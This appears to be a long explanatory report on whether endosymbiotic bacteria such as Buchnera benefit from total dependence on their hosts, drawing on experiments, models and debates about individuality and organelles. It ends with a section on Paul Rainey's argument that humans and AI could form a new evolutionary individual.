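To find out whether a symbiont benefits, researchers have to compare its fitness inside the host with its fitness where it would otherwise live. Fitness means success in leaving descendants. Because bacteria reproduce by dividing, population growth is often a reasonable measure of fitness.

Garcia and Gerardo's model experiment used the bobtail squid and *Vibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that young squid take up from seawater. Researchers tested strains that are common in wild squid and strains that are rare in them. Both kinds grew equally well in squid, and equally well in filtered seawater. In unfiltered seawater, which contains other microbes and predators, the common strains declined sharply. These strains therefore do better in a squid than in the open sea. The researchers would have missed this if they had used only filtered water.

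A squid also expels about 95 per cent of its *V. fischeri* every day, and the bacterium is more abundant in waters where squid live. Its growth inside squid therefore adds to the population outside. Garcia and Gerardo knew of very few other experiments showing a benefit to a symbiont.

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the symbiont has already adapted to its host. Brockhurst, Cameron and Beckerman (2024), in *Fitness trade-offs and the origins of endosymbiosis*, describe mutations in the *V. fischeri* gene *binK* that help the bacterium colonise a new species of squid but reduce its fitness outside the host. A symbiont with a long history of such changes will do badly on its own, so the comparison will favour life in the host even if the symbiont's ancestors did just as well outside.

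*Buchnera* is the extreme case because it does not grow outside aphids, so any comparison of its growth inside and outside them will favor life inside. The comparison would give the same result even if moving into aphids had harmed the bacterium, because it reflects the genes *Buchnera* has lost since then.

A more informative comparison would be with *Buchnera*'s free-living ancestor, but that bacterium lived more than 100 million years ago. *E. coli* is a living relative, but it cannot stand in for the ancestor because it has had its own long history in animal guts. Researchers also could not repair *Buchnera* for the test without restoring well over a thousand genes, which would make it a different bacterium.

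### *Chlorella* in *Paramecium*

Researchers can make the comparison with *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism that eats bacteria and also houses green algae called *Chlorella*. A host cell a little over a tenth of a millimetre long can contain about 700 algae. The algae give the host an estimated 57 per cent of the carbon they capture, mainly as the sugar maltose, according to *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*. In return, the host supplies nitrogen. Each partner can grow without the other.

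Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew the host and its photosynthetic symbiont together and separately at several light levels, including darkness. They also gave the hosts either plenty of bacteria to eat or very few.

At the highest light level, hosts with algae grew five times as fast as hosts without them when food was scarce, and about twice as fast when it was plentiful. In the dark, the algae harmed their hosts, which died faster than they reproduced. At intermediate light levels, the algae made no clear difference.

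Algae grown alone became more abundant as the light increased, but those in hosts were most abundant in dim light and least abundant in the brightest light, where their hosts gained the most. Lowe and colleagues found no conditions in which both partners benefited.

Algae outside hosts thrived in bright light, so the light itself did not seem to harm them. The hosts were more likely limiting the number of algae inside them, perhaps because each alga produces more sugar in bright light and the hosts need fewer. Algae in hosts also photosynthesised less efficiently than algae outside, a sign that the hosts gave them little nitrogen. Some algae escaped and formed small free-living populations in dim light, but none did in the brightest light, where they would have gained the most from leaving.

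This is good evidence that a host can exploit a symbiont that feeds it, but the algae grown alone were in a laboratory medium without predators or parasites, much like *V. fischeri* in filtered seawater. Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that hosts might protect algae from such enemies in a pond. A host cell also has less room for algae than a flask does, and this alone could produce part of the difference in numbers.

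Biologists still disagree about what to call the relationship. Asari and Kodama (2026), in *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*, describe it as a mutualism because each partner provides the other with useful substances. This exchange does not establish whether the algae leave more descendants than they would alone. The answer may also vary with conditions, as Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report for another single-celled host and its alga in *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis*.

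A host can exploit a symbiont without making it dependent. Minter, Lowe and colleagues found that *Paramecium* is more likely to evolve to depend on its *Chlorella* algae than the algae are to depend on it. Lowe and colleagues suggest that conflict favours symbionts that keep the ability to live alone. If so, *Chlorella* is an imperfect guide to *Buchnera*, because researchers can test only symbionts that can still live alone, and these may be the ones their hosts exploited most.

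### Twenty measurements

In *The impacts of host association and perturbation on symbiont fitness*, Hoang, Salguero-Gómez and colleagues (2024) combined published measurements for many kinds of symbiont. They found 63 suitable studies from 1994 to 2020, with 161 effect sizes, each a measured difference in symbiont fitness. Most of these compared symbionts in different environments or in hosts of different ages. Only 11 studies, with 20 effect sizes, compared symbionts with and without a host.

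On average, living with a host made no statistically significant difference to the bacteria (p = 0.531). The measurements were so few and varied so much that the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Large gains for some symbionts could also have cancelled out large losses for others.

The way Hoang and colleagues calculated the differences also makes a benefit harder to detect. They subtracted fitness outside the host from fitness inside it, then divided by fitness inside. A symbiont that is ten times as abundant inside scores +90 per cent, while one that is ten times as abundant outside scores −900 per cent. They took cube roots to reduce the influence of extreme values, but a tenfold loss still counts about twice as much as a tenfold gain.

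Many of the experiments also had the weaknesses that Garcia and Gerardo had warned about. Some grew symbionts in rich media unlike anything they encounter in nature, and few allowed for the different amounts of space inside and outside a host. Counting symbionts in one host can also miss how many reach the next host, which matters most to their long-term survival.

The analysis could not include symbionts that nobody can grow without a host. Hoang and colleagues list 35 well-known species of this kind separately. Their results undermine the general assumption that symbionts benefit from symbiosis, but include no measurements of bacteria like *Buchnera*.

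### A model of partners that cannot separate

Mathematical models can include symbionts that researchers cannot grow in isolation. In their July 2026 preprint, Lynch and colleagues start with two partners that already cannot live apart and work out how each should evolve to treat the other.

In the model, each symbiont has a score *s*, which is positive if it provides resources to its host and negative if it takes them. Each host has a score *h*, which is positive if it extracts resources from its symbionts. These scores determine the fitness of the host, *W*ₕ, and of the symbiont, *W*ₛ:

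*W*ₕ = exp(α*s* + δ*h*)

*W*ₛ = exp(−β*s* − ε*h*)

The parameters α, β, δ and ε are positive. α measures how much the host gains from each unit of help the symbiont gives, and β measures how much the symbiont loses by giving it. δ and ε measure the same gain and loss for each unit the host extracts. If both scores are zero, both fitnesses are 1. This baseline represents two partners that are stuck together but have not evolved to help or harm each other.

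Suppose all four coefficients are 0.001. If *h* and *s* both rise to 50, the host's fitness is exp(0.1), or about 1.11, and the symbiont's is exp(−0.1), or about 0.90. The symbiont is then helping the host while losing fitness itself. If *s* instead falls to −50 while *h* stays at zero, the host's fitness drops to about 0.95 and the symbiont's rises to about 1.05.

A third possibility is that *s* falls to −50 while *h* rises to 50. The two terms in each formula then cancel, and both fitnesses return to 1. Lynch and colleagues call this a stalemate. Each partner has evolved to take from the other, and neither is better off than at the start. Such a pair could look like a mutualism because neither partner can live alone.

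Selection among hosts always favours a higher *h*, and in a large population it usually prevails over drift. The symbiont's score is harder to predict because selection inside hosts lowers it, while selection among hosts raises it. If mutations are equally likely to raise or lower *s*, the two effects balance when:

α*N* = β(*K* + 2*Nm*)

Here *N* is the number of hosts, *K* is the number of symbionts in each, and *m* is the chance that a host receives a symbiont from elsewhere in a given generation. Symbionts evolve to serve their hosts if the left side is larger, and to exploit them if the right side is. When selection is strong, a small change in one of these numbers can switch the outcome almost completely.

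Suppose a million hosts carry 1,000 symbionts each, and β is 100 times α. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, the left side is 1,000,000α and the right side is 100,000α, so the symbionts evolve to help their hosts. If one host in a hundred also receives an outside symbiont in each generation, the right side rises to 2,100,000α, and the symbionts evolve to exploit their hosts. Even rare movement between hosts can change the outcome, because it lets selfish symbionts spread beyond the hosts they harm.

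In the model, hosts can evolve to make symbionts serve them, but symbionts cannot do the same to hosts. A host treats all the symbionts competing within it alike, so a more generous host gives none of them an advantage over the others. Lynch and colleagues found it hard to see how symbionts could make hosts serve them, since selection among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

### Which conditions *Buchnera* meets

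The table applies the model's main conditions to *Buchnera*.

| Condition | Outcome it favours | Does *Buchnera* meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbionts move between hosts | Exploitation | No clear transfers between aphid lineages |
| There are many hosts | Service | Probably, with an effective population of about a million |
| Many symbionts compete in each host | Exploitation | Millions of cells in an adult, but an effective size of only 10 to 20 |
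| Symbionts mutate quickly | Exploitation | Yes |
| Symbionts increase their own numbers in the host | Exploitation | Probably not |
| Selection is stronger on symbionts than on hosts | Exploitation | For some mutants; unknown for most |

The aphid probably does most to set *Buchnera*'s numbers, according to *Effect of Host Genotype on Symbiont Titer in the Aphid—Buchnera Symbiosis*.

The prediction depends heavily on the choice of *K*. The effective size is more appropriate than a count of every cell, because *K* determines how well selection inside a host can overcome drift. With a million aphids and a *K* of 15, *Buchnera* should evolve to exploit aphids only if β is more than about 67,000 times α. If *K* is 1,800, the estimated number of bacteria that enter each egg, the threshold falls to about 560 times. If *K* is 20 million, *Buchnera* should evolve to exploit aphids even when β is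 only a tenth of α.

*Strong within-host selection in a maternally inherited obligate symbiont* (Perreau, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with paired *Buchnera* variants in which the largest advantage was about 0.5 per aphid generation. With a *K* of 15 and a million aphids, the model predicts that selection among aphids would outweigh even this advantage if the mutation reduced an aphid's reproduction by more than about 0.001 per cent. No laboratory experiment could detect so small an effect, so a selfish mutant that seems harmless there might still fail in the wild.

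On these figures, the model predicts that *Buchnera* should serve aphids to its own detriment rather than exploit them or reach a stalemate. This result is tentative because nobody has measured α for most mutations and *Buchnera* does not fit all the model's assumptions. Lynch and colleagues assume that each host contains only one type of symbiont at a time, since new variants quickly take over or disappear, but Perreau and colleagues followed two variants in the same aphids for generations. Fast mutation also increases the number of hosts needed for service to evolve, because several mutations compete at once and selection among hosts becomes less efficient.

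A deeper problem is that the model assumes any change in *s* that helps one partner harms the other. In one of Perreau and colleagues' pairs, however, the variant that outcompeted the other inside the aphids was also better for the aphids. If many mutations are like this one, the partners' interests conflict less than the model assumes.

The model also cannot show whether *Buchnera* gained by moving into aphids, because its baseline is a host and bacterium that already cannot separate. Lynch and colleagues accept that some partnerships may have begun by opening up a new way of life, as in many sap-feeding insects. They doubt that this shows who benefits later, and give the example of a cicada locked into a 17-year life cycle, which they say has hardly made an energetic advance.

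Lynch and colleagues describe a symbiont that serves its host as acting against its own best interests. Brockhurst and colleagues argue instead that inheritance from parent to offspring, combined with dependence, strongly aligns the partners' interests. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Lynch and colleagues measure a symbiont's fitness by its success against others in the same host. Over several aphid generations, however, competition between aphids can make serving the aphid the better strategy for the bacterium.

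### Success by numbers

One reply to all these doubts is that *Buchnera* has obviously done well. *A Genomic Reappraisal of Symbiotic Function in the Aphid/Buchnera Symbiosis* calls the association "so successful" that almost all aphids now carry the bacterium. A billion aphids weighing a milligram each would contain at least 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) *Buchnera*. Few animals could match that number, and it might seem unlikely that a bacterium would reach it without gaining anything from aphids.

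But a large population is evidence of a benefit only if it would have been smaller without the host. In bright light, *Chlorella* algae were more abundant without *Paramecium* hosts, even though one host can contain seven hundred of them.

Whether *Buchnera* benefits from living inside aphids depends on the alternative. Today's *Buchnera* does better inside aphids than outside them by any measure, but only because it can no longer live elsewhere. Nobody knows whether it does better than its lineage would have done by staying free-living. That lineage might have died out long ago, or it might have become far more numerous than *Buchnera*. Bacteria do not need a host to become abundant, since the free-living marine bacterium *Prochlorococcus* has an effective population more than a thousand times as large as *Buchnera*'s. But *Buchnera*'s ancestor lived in a different environment, so this comparison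 does not show how abundant its free-living descendants would have become.

The answer also depends on whether one counts all the bacteria or only those that leave descendants. Garcia and Gerardo compare symbionts to cattle, which are numerous because people breed them, though most are slaughtered before they reproduce. Most *Buchnera* cells likewise have no descendants in the next generation of aphids. If an aphid with 20 million *Buchnera* has 50 young and passes 1,800 cells to each, it passes on only 90,000 cells, or less than half of one per cent.

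The comparison with cattle makes the bacteria's position look worse than it is. A slaughtered animal's particular combination of genes is lost, but the *Buchnera* in one aphid are nearly identical, so the cells that reach the embryos carry almost the same genes as those that die. Hoang, Morran and Gerardo (2019) argue in *Can a Symbiont (Also) Be Food?* that when a host digests some of its symbionts, the surviving cells can maintain the fitness of the whole clone. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis* reports that *Paramecium* continuously digests some of its *Chlorella*. The remaining algae can still multiply.

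Counting clones instead of cells removes the objection about dead bacteria, but it also shrinks the total. Millions of nearly identical cells in one aphid then count roughly as one, so the number of successes is closer to the number of aphids. Counting copies of the genome would instead inflate the total, because each *Buchnera* cell contains many of them. Garcia and Gerardo warn against using gene copies to count rhizobia for the same reason.

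The result is different again for individual genes. The genes that *Buchnera* kept now exist in vast numbers of copies, but about three quarters of its ancestor's genes are gone from the *Buchnera* of the pea aphid.

Having more bacteria in each aphid does not necessarily benefit the bacteria either. Pea aphid lines with larger *Buchnera* populations tend to reproduce more slowly, so a *Buchnera* clone could become more numerous inside one aphid and still reach fewer aphids in the next generation. The best available measure of *Buchnera*'s success is therefore the number of aphids that inherit it, which is equally a measure of the aphids' success.

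## Whether total dependence counts as persisting

If nobody can measure *Buchnera*'s success separately from the aphid's, it is unclear whether *Buchnera* is still a separate party that could succeed or fail. It persists as a lineage because its line of descent is unbroken. To persist as a partner, a lineage must also remain a distinct party with functions, reproduction or interests of its own. It stops being a partner if it becomes part of its host, even if its descent continues.

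The literature offers five criteria that bear on this:

- **Unbroken descent:** today's cells descend from earlier cells of the same lineage without a gap.
- **Separate reproduction:** the lineage copies itself with its own machinery, and the host does not fully control when or how often.
- **Self-maintenance:** the lineage makes or takes up what it needs to keep its cells working.
- **Capacity to adapt:** its members differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how many descendants they leave.
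- **Distinct interests:** some changes would help the lineage spread while harming the host.

Lineage persistence requires only unbroken descent. The other four concern persistence as a partner, and they come mostly from a related debate about what counts as a biological individual.

### Reproducers that need outside machinery

Stencel (2016), in *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis*, sets out the idea of a Darwinian population, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith developed in a 2009 book. The members of such a population vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variation affects how many offspring they have. The members must also affect one another's success. Any population of this kind can evolve by natural selection.

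Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer. A simple reproducer, such as a free-living bacterium, has its own reproductive machinery and needs only resources from outside. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus, depends entirely on machinery outside itself. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, is made of smaller things that can also reproduce.

*Buchnera* is close to a simple reproducer, while the smallest *Vidania* seem closer to viruses. Viruses evolve quickly even though cells copy them, so a lineage can rely completely on a host's machinery and still adapt. But viruses also move between hosts and often exchange genes, and *Vidania* does neither, so the comparison doesn't show that *Vidania* still adapts.

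Godfrey-Smith also describes competition with a number between 0 and 1, which measures how far one individual's gain in reproduction reduces another's. Stencel extends this measure to members of different species, and prefers it to metaphors such as calling endosymbionts slaves. Two *Buchnera* competing for a place in the same embryo would score close to 1, because a place that one takes is lost to the other. *Buchnera* and its own aphid would score much lower, because an aphid with more daughters gives its bacteria more hosts. If their score were exactly 0, no gain in the bacterium's reproduction would reduce the aphid's, and *Buchnera* would have no interests distinct from the aphid's.

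### Organisms made of two species

Queller and Strassmann (2009), in *Beyond society*, define organisms by cooperation. They argue that all organisms began as groups of simpler units, and that such a group is an organism when its parts cooperate almost completely and have hardly any conflict. On this view, an organism can do without many familiar features, including physical contact between its parts, growth from a single cell, shared inheritance and even membership of the same species. An aphid and its *Buchnera* could therefore be one organism. Queller and Strassmann later applied the same definition to such cases in *Problems of multi-species organisms*.

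The more completely a symbiont cooperates, the less it counts as an organism in its own right, and so the less clearly it persists as a partner. A *Buchnera* that never harmed an aphid would have become part of the aphid, while a selfish one would still be a separate organism. The mutant that spread through laboratory aphids without any detectable benefit to them suggests that *Buchnera* has not been fully absorbed.

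The philosopher Clarke (2025), in *The units of life*, starts from evolution instead. *Ellen Clarke’s The Units of Life*, a review of the book by Dupré (2026), describes her individuals as units that can found a new evolving lineage. They depend on two kinds of mechanism. Policing mechanisms suppress competition among the parts. Growth from a single cell, for instance, makes an animal's cells genetically almost identical, so they have little to compete over. Demarcation mechanisms, such as sex, make individuals different from one another, which gives selection differences to act on.

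*Buchnera*'s transmission bottleneck looks like a policing mechanism because it leaves the bacteria in an aphid genetically nearly identical. The policing is imperfect, since new mutants still arise and sometimes spread. But Clarke treats individuality as a matter of degree, so imperfect policing does not exclude *Buchnera* from the aphid individual.

Inheritance matters much more to Clarke than to Queller and Strassmann. A squid's glowing bacteria come from seawater in each generation, so on Clarke's account they are not part of the squid individual, however well they cooperate. Mitochondria are part of it, and Dupré thinks that symbionts which regularly pass to offspring may be too. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* points out that Queller and Strassmann's definition does not depend on how the parts are inherited.

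Dupré objects that a concept of the individual should let biologists count individuals, which is difficult if the boundary depends on how much error they will tolerate. He would rather treat organisms and lineages as processes, which can merge, split and have vague boundaries. On that view, *Buchnera* need not have stopped being a partner and become part of the aphid at any particular moment. That description seems right, but a lineage that can still act against its host differs from one that cannot.

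Biologists call the complete change an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that transitions between unrelated partners require aligned reproductive interests and joint inheritance. The parts lose much of their autonomy. *Buchnera* is reliably inherited with its host, but their reproductive interests are less completely aligned.

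*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* describes a more precise starting point proposed by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma. In his view, the transition to cells with organelles began when the host cell entirely enclosed the bacteria and the two reproduced together, with no possibility of going back. *Buchnera* comes very close to meeting this standard, but it still briefly leaves the mother's cells on its way to each embryo, which allowed researchers to replace one strain with another.

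### When a symbiont becomes an organelle

Mitochondria are the standard example of bacteria that became organelles. Biologists have argued for decades about whether any insect symbiont has done the same, and the most common test has been whether the symbiont imports proteins from its host.

In 1985, Cavalier-Smith and Lee proposed that a symbiont counts as an organelle once its genes have moved to the host's nucleus and the host sends the resulting proteins back to it. The textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* gives a looser definition, which requires only that the host supply proteins for some function other than nutrition. The looser definition matters for insects because hardly any symbiont genes have moved to insect chromosomes, but insects appear to send other proteins to their bacteria.

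*What's in a name?* (Gruber, 2019) reviews several later proposals. Eva Nowack pointed out that many of the proteins hosts send to their symbionts did not originate in those symbionts. Import might therefore begin early, as a way for the host to control the bacterium, and only later allow it to lose genes. She suggested drawing the line between symbiont and organelle where gene loss makes the symbiont unable to survive and multiply without imported proteins. She also required that the host inherit the symbiont and benefit from it.

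The smallest *Vidania* probably meet Nowack's test, although the only evidence is the genes they lack. *Buchnera* probably does not, since nobody has shown that the bacterium needs the one aphid protein known to enter its cells.

Patrick Keeling and John Archibald thought no single test would be enough to separate endosymbionts from organelles. They considered how far the partners share genes and proteins, how closely their cell divisions and inheritance are coordinated, and how much their metabolisms depend on each other. All three vary by degree, and Keeling and Archibald predicted that the line would never be completely clear. Another group proposed the word "symbionelle" for insect symbionts whose genomes are too small to support even a minimal cell in a rich medium.

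By Gruber's own test, which concerns recombination, a symbiont would become an organelle and lose its own species name once its recombination, population size and formation of new species are tied to the host's. In corals, he notes, one animal can contain several strains of algae, and young corals of many species take up new algae from the sea. The algae and corals breed separately, so either can form new species without the other. When an animal species splits, by contrast, its mitochondria split with it, and the two have the same effective population size.

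By this test, *Buchnera aphidicola* has a good claim to be an organelle, since its family tree matches the aphids' and it does not move between aphid lineages. In the pea aphid, *Acyrthosiphon pisum*, it would count as part of the insect despite having about 590 genes. Nowack's test gives a different answer. Both tests are based on the same facts about how *Buchnera* lives, but they differ in which kind of integration they treat as most important.

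#### *Carsonella* and the smallest *Vidania*

The same difficulty affects the claim by Tamames and colleagues that *Carsonella* is no longer a living organism. They required a living organism to have its own genes for copying DNA and making proteins. Microbial Menagerie's *Meet Carsonella ruddii* recounts their suggestion that the bacterium might use proteins that the insect's nucleus provides for its mitochondria. If so, *Carsonella* fails their test because of where the genes are, even though its cells still copy DNA and make proteins.

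Nancy Moran described *Carsonella* more cautiously in 2006, telling Scientific American that it would be "very much like an organelle" if some of its missing genes had moved to the insect. Researchers later found little evidence of such a transfer. There is good evidence that *Carsonella* has lost the ability to maintain itself, but calling it non-living adds nothing to that finding. The bacterium still divides, and psyllids have passed it down for more than 50 million years.

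Michalik and colleagues make a weaker claim about the smallest *Vidania*, writing that these bacteria come very close to organelles in how much they depend on their hosts, "further blurring the bacteria-organelle boundary". These *Vidania* have lost genes including *dnaA* and *dnaC*, which bacteria normally use to start copying their DNA, but keep some of the genes for continuing the process. Michalik and colleagues infer that the insect starts or regulates the copying. In mitochondria, by contrast, the host supplies all the core proteins for copying DNA and making proteins.

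Michalik and colleagues describe the boundary between these bacteria and organelles as blurred, but they still use it when they call these the smallest genomes outside organelles. That is reasonable, because they compare dependence and have no direct evidence about how the proteins arrive.

Biologists cannot infer from any of these labels how long a lineage will last. Reclassifying *Vidania* as an organelle would not make it any safer from replacement. Even mitochondria, which are organelles, can be lost. Gruber mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that is the only eukaryote (an organism whose cells have a nucleus) known to have lost its mitochondria altogether. The facts behind the labels are more useful. For example, a symbiont that cannot start copying its DNA without the host has lost some control over its own reproduction.

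### Five lineages compared

The entries in this table are interpretations of the evidence made for this report. No source applies all five criteria to all five lineages, and several entries could reasonably be different.

| Lineage | Unbroken descent | Separate reproduction | Self-maintenance | Capacity to adapt | Distinct interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Buchnera*, pea aphid | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes, but limited | Some |
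| *Carsonella* | Yes | Doubtful | No | Not shown | Not tested |
| Smallest *Vidania* | Yes | Probably not | No | Not shown | Not tested |
| *Hodgkinia* in *Magicicada* | Yes, as many lineages | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Mitochondria | Yes | No | No | Limited, mostly through the nucleus | A few |

*Buchnera* gets "partly" for reproduction because it copies its own DNA, but the aphid houses it and has the most influence over its numbers. It also gets "partly" for self-maintenance because it can make proteins and release energy but cannot build its own membranes. Its capacity to adapt is the best supported entry in its row. Variants of *Buchnera* differ in heat tolerance and in how well they compete, and selection can act on both. But *Buchnera* cannot acquire genes from other bacteria, so it can adapt only through changes to its existing genome.

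The interests of *Buchnera* overlap heavily with the aphid's but are not identical, since selfish mutants can spread inside an aphid. *Buchnera* also reaches the next generation only through females, so a change that gave an aphid more daughters and fewer sons could help the bacterium even if it harmed the aphid's other genes.

*Carsonella* is listed as "not shown" under adaptation, even though selection has preserved most of its genes for tens of millions of years. This preservation does not show that *Carsonella* can evolve anything new, because selection that only maintains old functions would leave the same evidence. Such selection could also act entirely through the success of the psyllids.

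The two smallest *Vidania* do not seem to have gained any genes either, but they may still adapt through small changes to their existing genes. Their proteins have changed very quickly, and nobody has tested whether any of the changes were improvements. Judging by the genes it lacks, *Vidania* probably does not reproduce separately, but this conclusion would need revising if it turned out to start copying its DNA in some unusual way.

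*Hodgkinia* is the hardest case. Its descent is unbroken, but the lineages persist with all their functions only as a group. Each lineage needs the others as well as the cicada, so self-maintenance gets a plain "no". Splitting appears to burden the cicada, but this is evidence that *Hodgkinia* has distinct interests only if splitting helps the bacterium, and it may be an accident that benefits neither.

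Mitochondria have the longest line of descent and show the fewest signs of being separate organisms. They can still adapt to some extent because their remaining genes mutate, but most of the genes they rely on are now in the host's nucleus and evolve there. Their evolutionary interests differ from the host's in a few ways, for the same reason as those of *Buchnera*. In species where only mothers pass on mitochondria, selection on mitochondria does not act against harm to males. Some plants carry mitochondrial variants that stop them from making pollen, which does not harm the mitochondria because they are inherited through seeds.

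### The case that dependence is survival

Every organism depends on others. Humans cannot make all their amino acids and have to eat organisms that can, yet nobody concludes that the human lineage has failed to persist. This comparison proves little about *Buchnera* on its own, because *Buchnera* cannot switch hosts the way humans can switch foods.

*Buchnera* depends on aphids, but aphids also depend on *Buchnera*, and most of them have not replaced it in more than 100 million years. If aphids still count as persisting despite this dependence, needing aphids cannot be enough to disqualify *Buchnera*.

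Dependence can also protect the partner that others depend on. Lynch and colleagues argue that the host cell and the mitochondrion probably became unable to lose each other once the host had stopped producing energy at its own outer membrane and the mitochondrion had given up many genes to the nucleus. The association might have harmed the host at first and still become permanent. They compare this to the spliceosome, the machinery that edits RNA in eukaryotic cells, which almost certainly descends from a genetic parasite but which those cells now need.

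Mutual dependence can outlast the benefit that started it. Oborník (2022), in *Organellar Evolution*, observes that cells often keep organelles that have lost the function that first made them useful, because the partners have since divided other tasks between them. Most eukaryotes that live without oxygen still have reduced mitochondria, although they can no longer use them to break down food with oxygen.

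Mitochondria are the best evidence for this side. They have lasted for over a billion years and occur in nearly all known eukaryotes. An earlier essay by Oborník, *In the beginning was the word*, compares such partnerships to domestication, in which animals and plants became dependent on people and far more numerous. As with *Buchnera*, large numbers alone do not show a benefit.

The case for counting totally dependent bacteria as persisting relies on their unbroken descent, and they meet that criterion. The capacity to adapt can also support the case, because viruses evolve while depending on cells for everything. The bacteria don't have to reproduce separately or maintain themselves for the case to hold.

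Mitochondria are an imperfect precedent for *Buchnera*, however. Many of the mitochondrial ancestor's genes moved to the host's nucleus, where they are still inherited, whereas *Buchnera*'s lost genes did not move to the aphid. If survival means the survival of genes, more of the mitochondrial ancestor has survived than the tiny mitochondrial genomes suggest, which is not true of *Buchnera*.

Some reduced mitochondria have lost all their DNA. Their membranes still descend from those of earlier mitochondria, so a strict criterion of unbroken descent would count them as surviving bacteria. This suggests that descent alone is too weak to capture what most people mean by survival.

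### The case that it is not

The opposing case is that *Buchnera* cannot leave, has little control and can be replaced. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, write that selection drives even long-established partners in directions that often harm the other, and list entrapment among the consequences for symbionts. Keeling and McCutcheon argue in *Endosymbiosis* that partners' interests can diverge even when the partnership looks permanent.

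Aphids usually cannot leave the partnership either, so *Buchnera*'s inability to leave does not settle the question. It matters more in combination with a lack of control. The aphid influences how much nitrogen reaches its bacteria, how many of them it carries and when they die. *Buchnera* can respond to some of these conditions but has no known way to set them. If its interests conflicted with the aphid's, it could not move to another host and could do little to change the outcome.

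The clearest difference between the aphid and its bacterium is that only the aphid is known to have continued with a different partner. Two partners can therefore depend on each other and still have very unequal prospects if the partnership ends.

These arguments rely on different criteria. The lack of control concerns separate reproduction, and the inability to leave follows from lost self-maintenance. Both matter mainly if the bacterium has interests that its host could override. If its interests fully matched the aphid's, control by the aphid would not harm it, and it would no longer be a separate party in Queller and Strassmann's sense. Evidence of remaining conflict therefore supports the view that *Buchnera* is still a partner and gives a reason to think that its weak position matters.

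Replaceability is different because it can end a bacterium's lineage, so it should worry even someone who cares only about whether the lineage survives. A bacterium that serves its host well can still disappear when the host acquires a better one.

Mitochondria are largely irreplaceable, but they have lost their autonomy. They show that a lineage can become part of its host and continue for a very long time. The bacterium that originally entered the host has survived if unbroken descent is enough, but not if survival requires separate reproduction and self-maintenance.

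### The lucky survivors

In *Symbiosis becoming permanent: Survival of the luckiest*, Keeling, McCutcheon and Doolittle (2015) question what anyone can learn from mitochondria and chloroplasts. They see these organelles as lucky survivors. Similar partnerships that failed long ago left no living descendants for comparison, so using only the survivors to judge how safe such partnerships are would be survivorship bias.

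A few such partnerships can survive for a very long time even if most end in extinction. Suppose that half of them end every 100 million years. After a billion years, about one in a thousand would remain. If ten thousand had begun, about ten would still exist, and each would look very stable. Nobody knows how many partnerships did begin, so the true rate of loss can't be calculated from the organelles that remain.

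Mitochondria are more than a single lucky case, though. The last common ancestor of living eukaryotes gave rise to a very large number of lineages, and almost all the known ones still have some form of mitochondrion. If each lineage had lost its mitochondria at the rate in the example, most would now lack them. Luck may explain why this partnership survived its early stages, but a steady risk of loss does not fit what happened afterwards.

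The distribution of mitochondria today shows that hosts have very rarely managed to do without them, but it cannot indicate how often host and mitochondria went extinct together, because lineages that died out after losing mitochondria they needed left no descendants to count.

Surveys of insects reduce the bias when they include hosts that have lost their old bacteria. The common ancestor of living planthoppers had *Vidania*, but Michalik and colleagues did not detect it in 62 of their 149 species, or about 42 per cent. This shows that even a very old partnership can end while the host lineage survives. The percentage is not the chance that a given lineage will lose *Vidania*, since one loss in an ancestor can account for its absence from many species today.

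The same survey also suggests that keeping more genes does not necessarily protect a bacterium from being lost. *Sulcia* has generally lost fewer genes than *Vidania*, yet the planthoppers with the two smallest *Vidania* genomes have lost *Sulcia*.

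## The argument that humans could become AI's dependent partner (2023–2026)

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has argued since 2023 that humans and artificial intelligence (AI) could become parts of one new individual, in a transition like the one that produced mitochondria. In the latest version of the argument, humans could end up as the subordinate part.

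Biologists distinguish two kinds of transition in individuality. In a fraternal transition, related units join together, as cells did when multicellular animals evolved. In an egalitarian transition, the partners are unrelated, like the two microbes that formed the first complex cell. "Egalitarian" refers to their separate origins and does not mean they end up equal.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a fraternal transition very unlikely for humans. Unlike beehives, human societies do not produce offspring societies that resemble them. People would also have strong reasons to break any rule that put the group's reproduction ahead of their own. But he considers an egalitarian transition with AI "imminently realizable".

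### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Natural selection can act on human–AI pairs only if the pairs differ, reproduce and leave offspring pairs that resemble them. Humans already meet these conditions. A personal AI system differs from others because it adapts to its user, but it has no offspring.

Rainey suggests that a simple rule could change this. A law could require everyone to have an AI device, and parents to copy the contents of their devices to a new one for each child. The child would then inherit a version of the parents' AI along with their genes, so the human and AI as a pair would have parents and offspring.

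The copying matters because it lets an AI system spread by helping its users have more children. Suppose half of all families use system A and have 2.2 children on average, and the other half use system B and have 2.0. If children inherit their parents' system, A's share rises to about 52 per cent in the next generation and about 72 per cent after ten generations. A's share would stay at half if children instead received one of the two systems at random, however much A helped its users.

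Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold because it imposes the conditions that natural selection needs from outside. The idea comes from research on how groups of microbes could begin to evolve as units. In one of his examples, bacteria form a separate mat around each reed in a pond. When a mat grows too heavy and collapses, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart, and the recolonisation amounts to reproduction, although the bacteria have not evolved a way to reproduce as a group.

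He also reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, one glowing red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, which then looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and started two new ones from each, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the wells at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both strains survived when they chose the yellowest wells.

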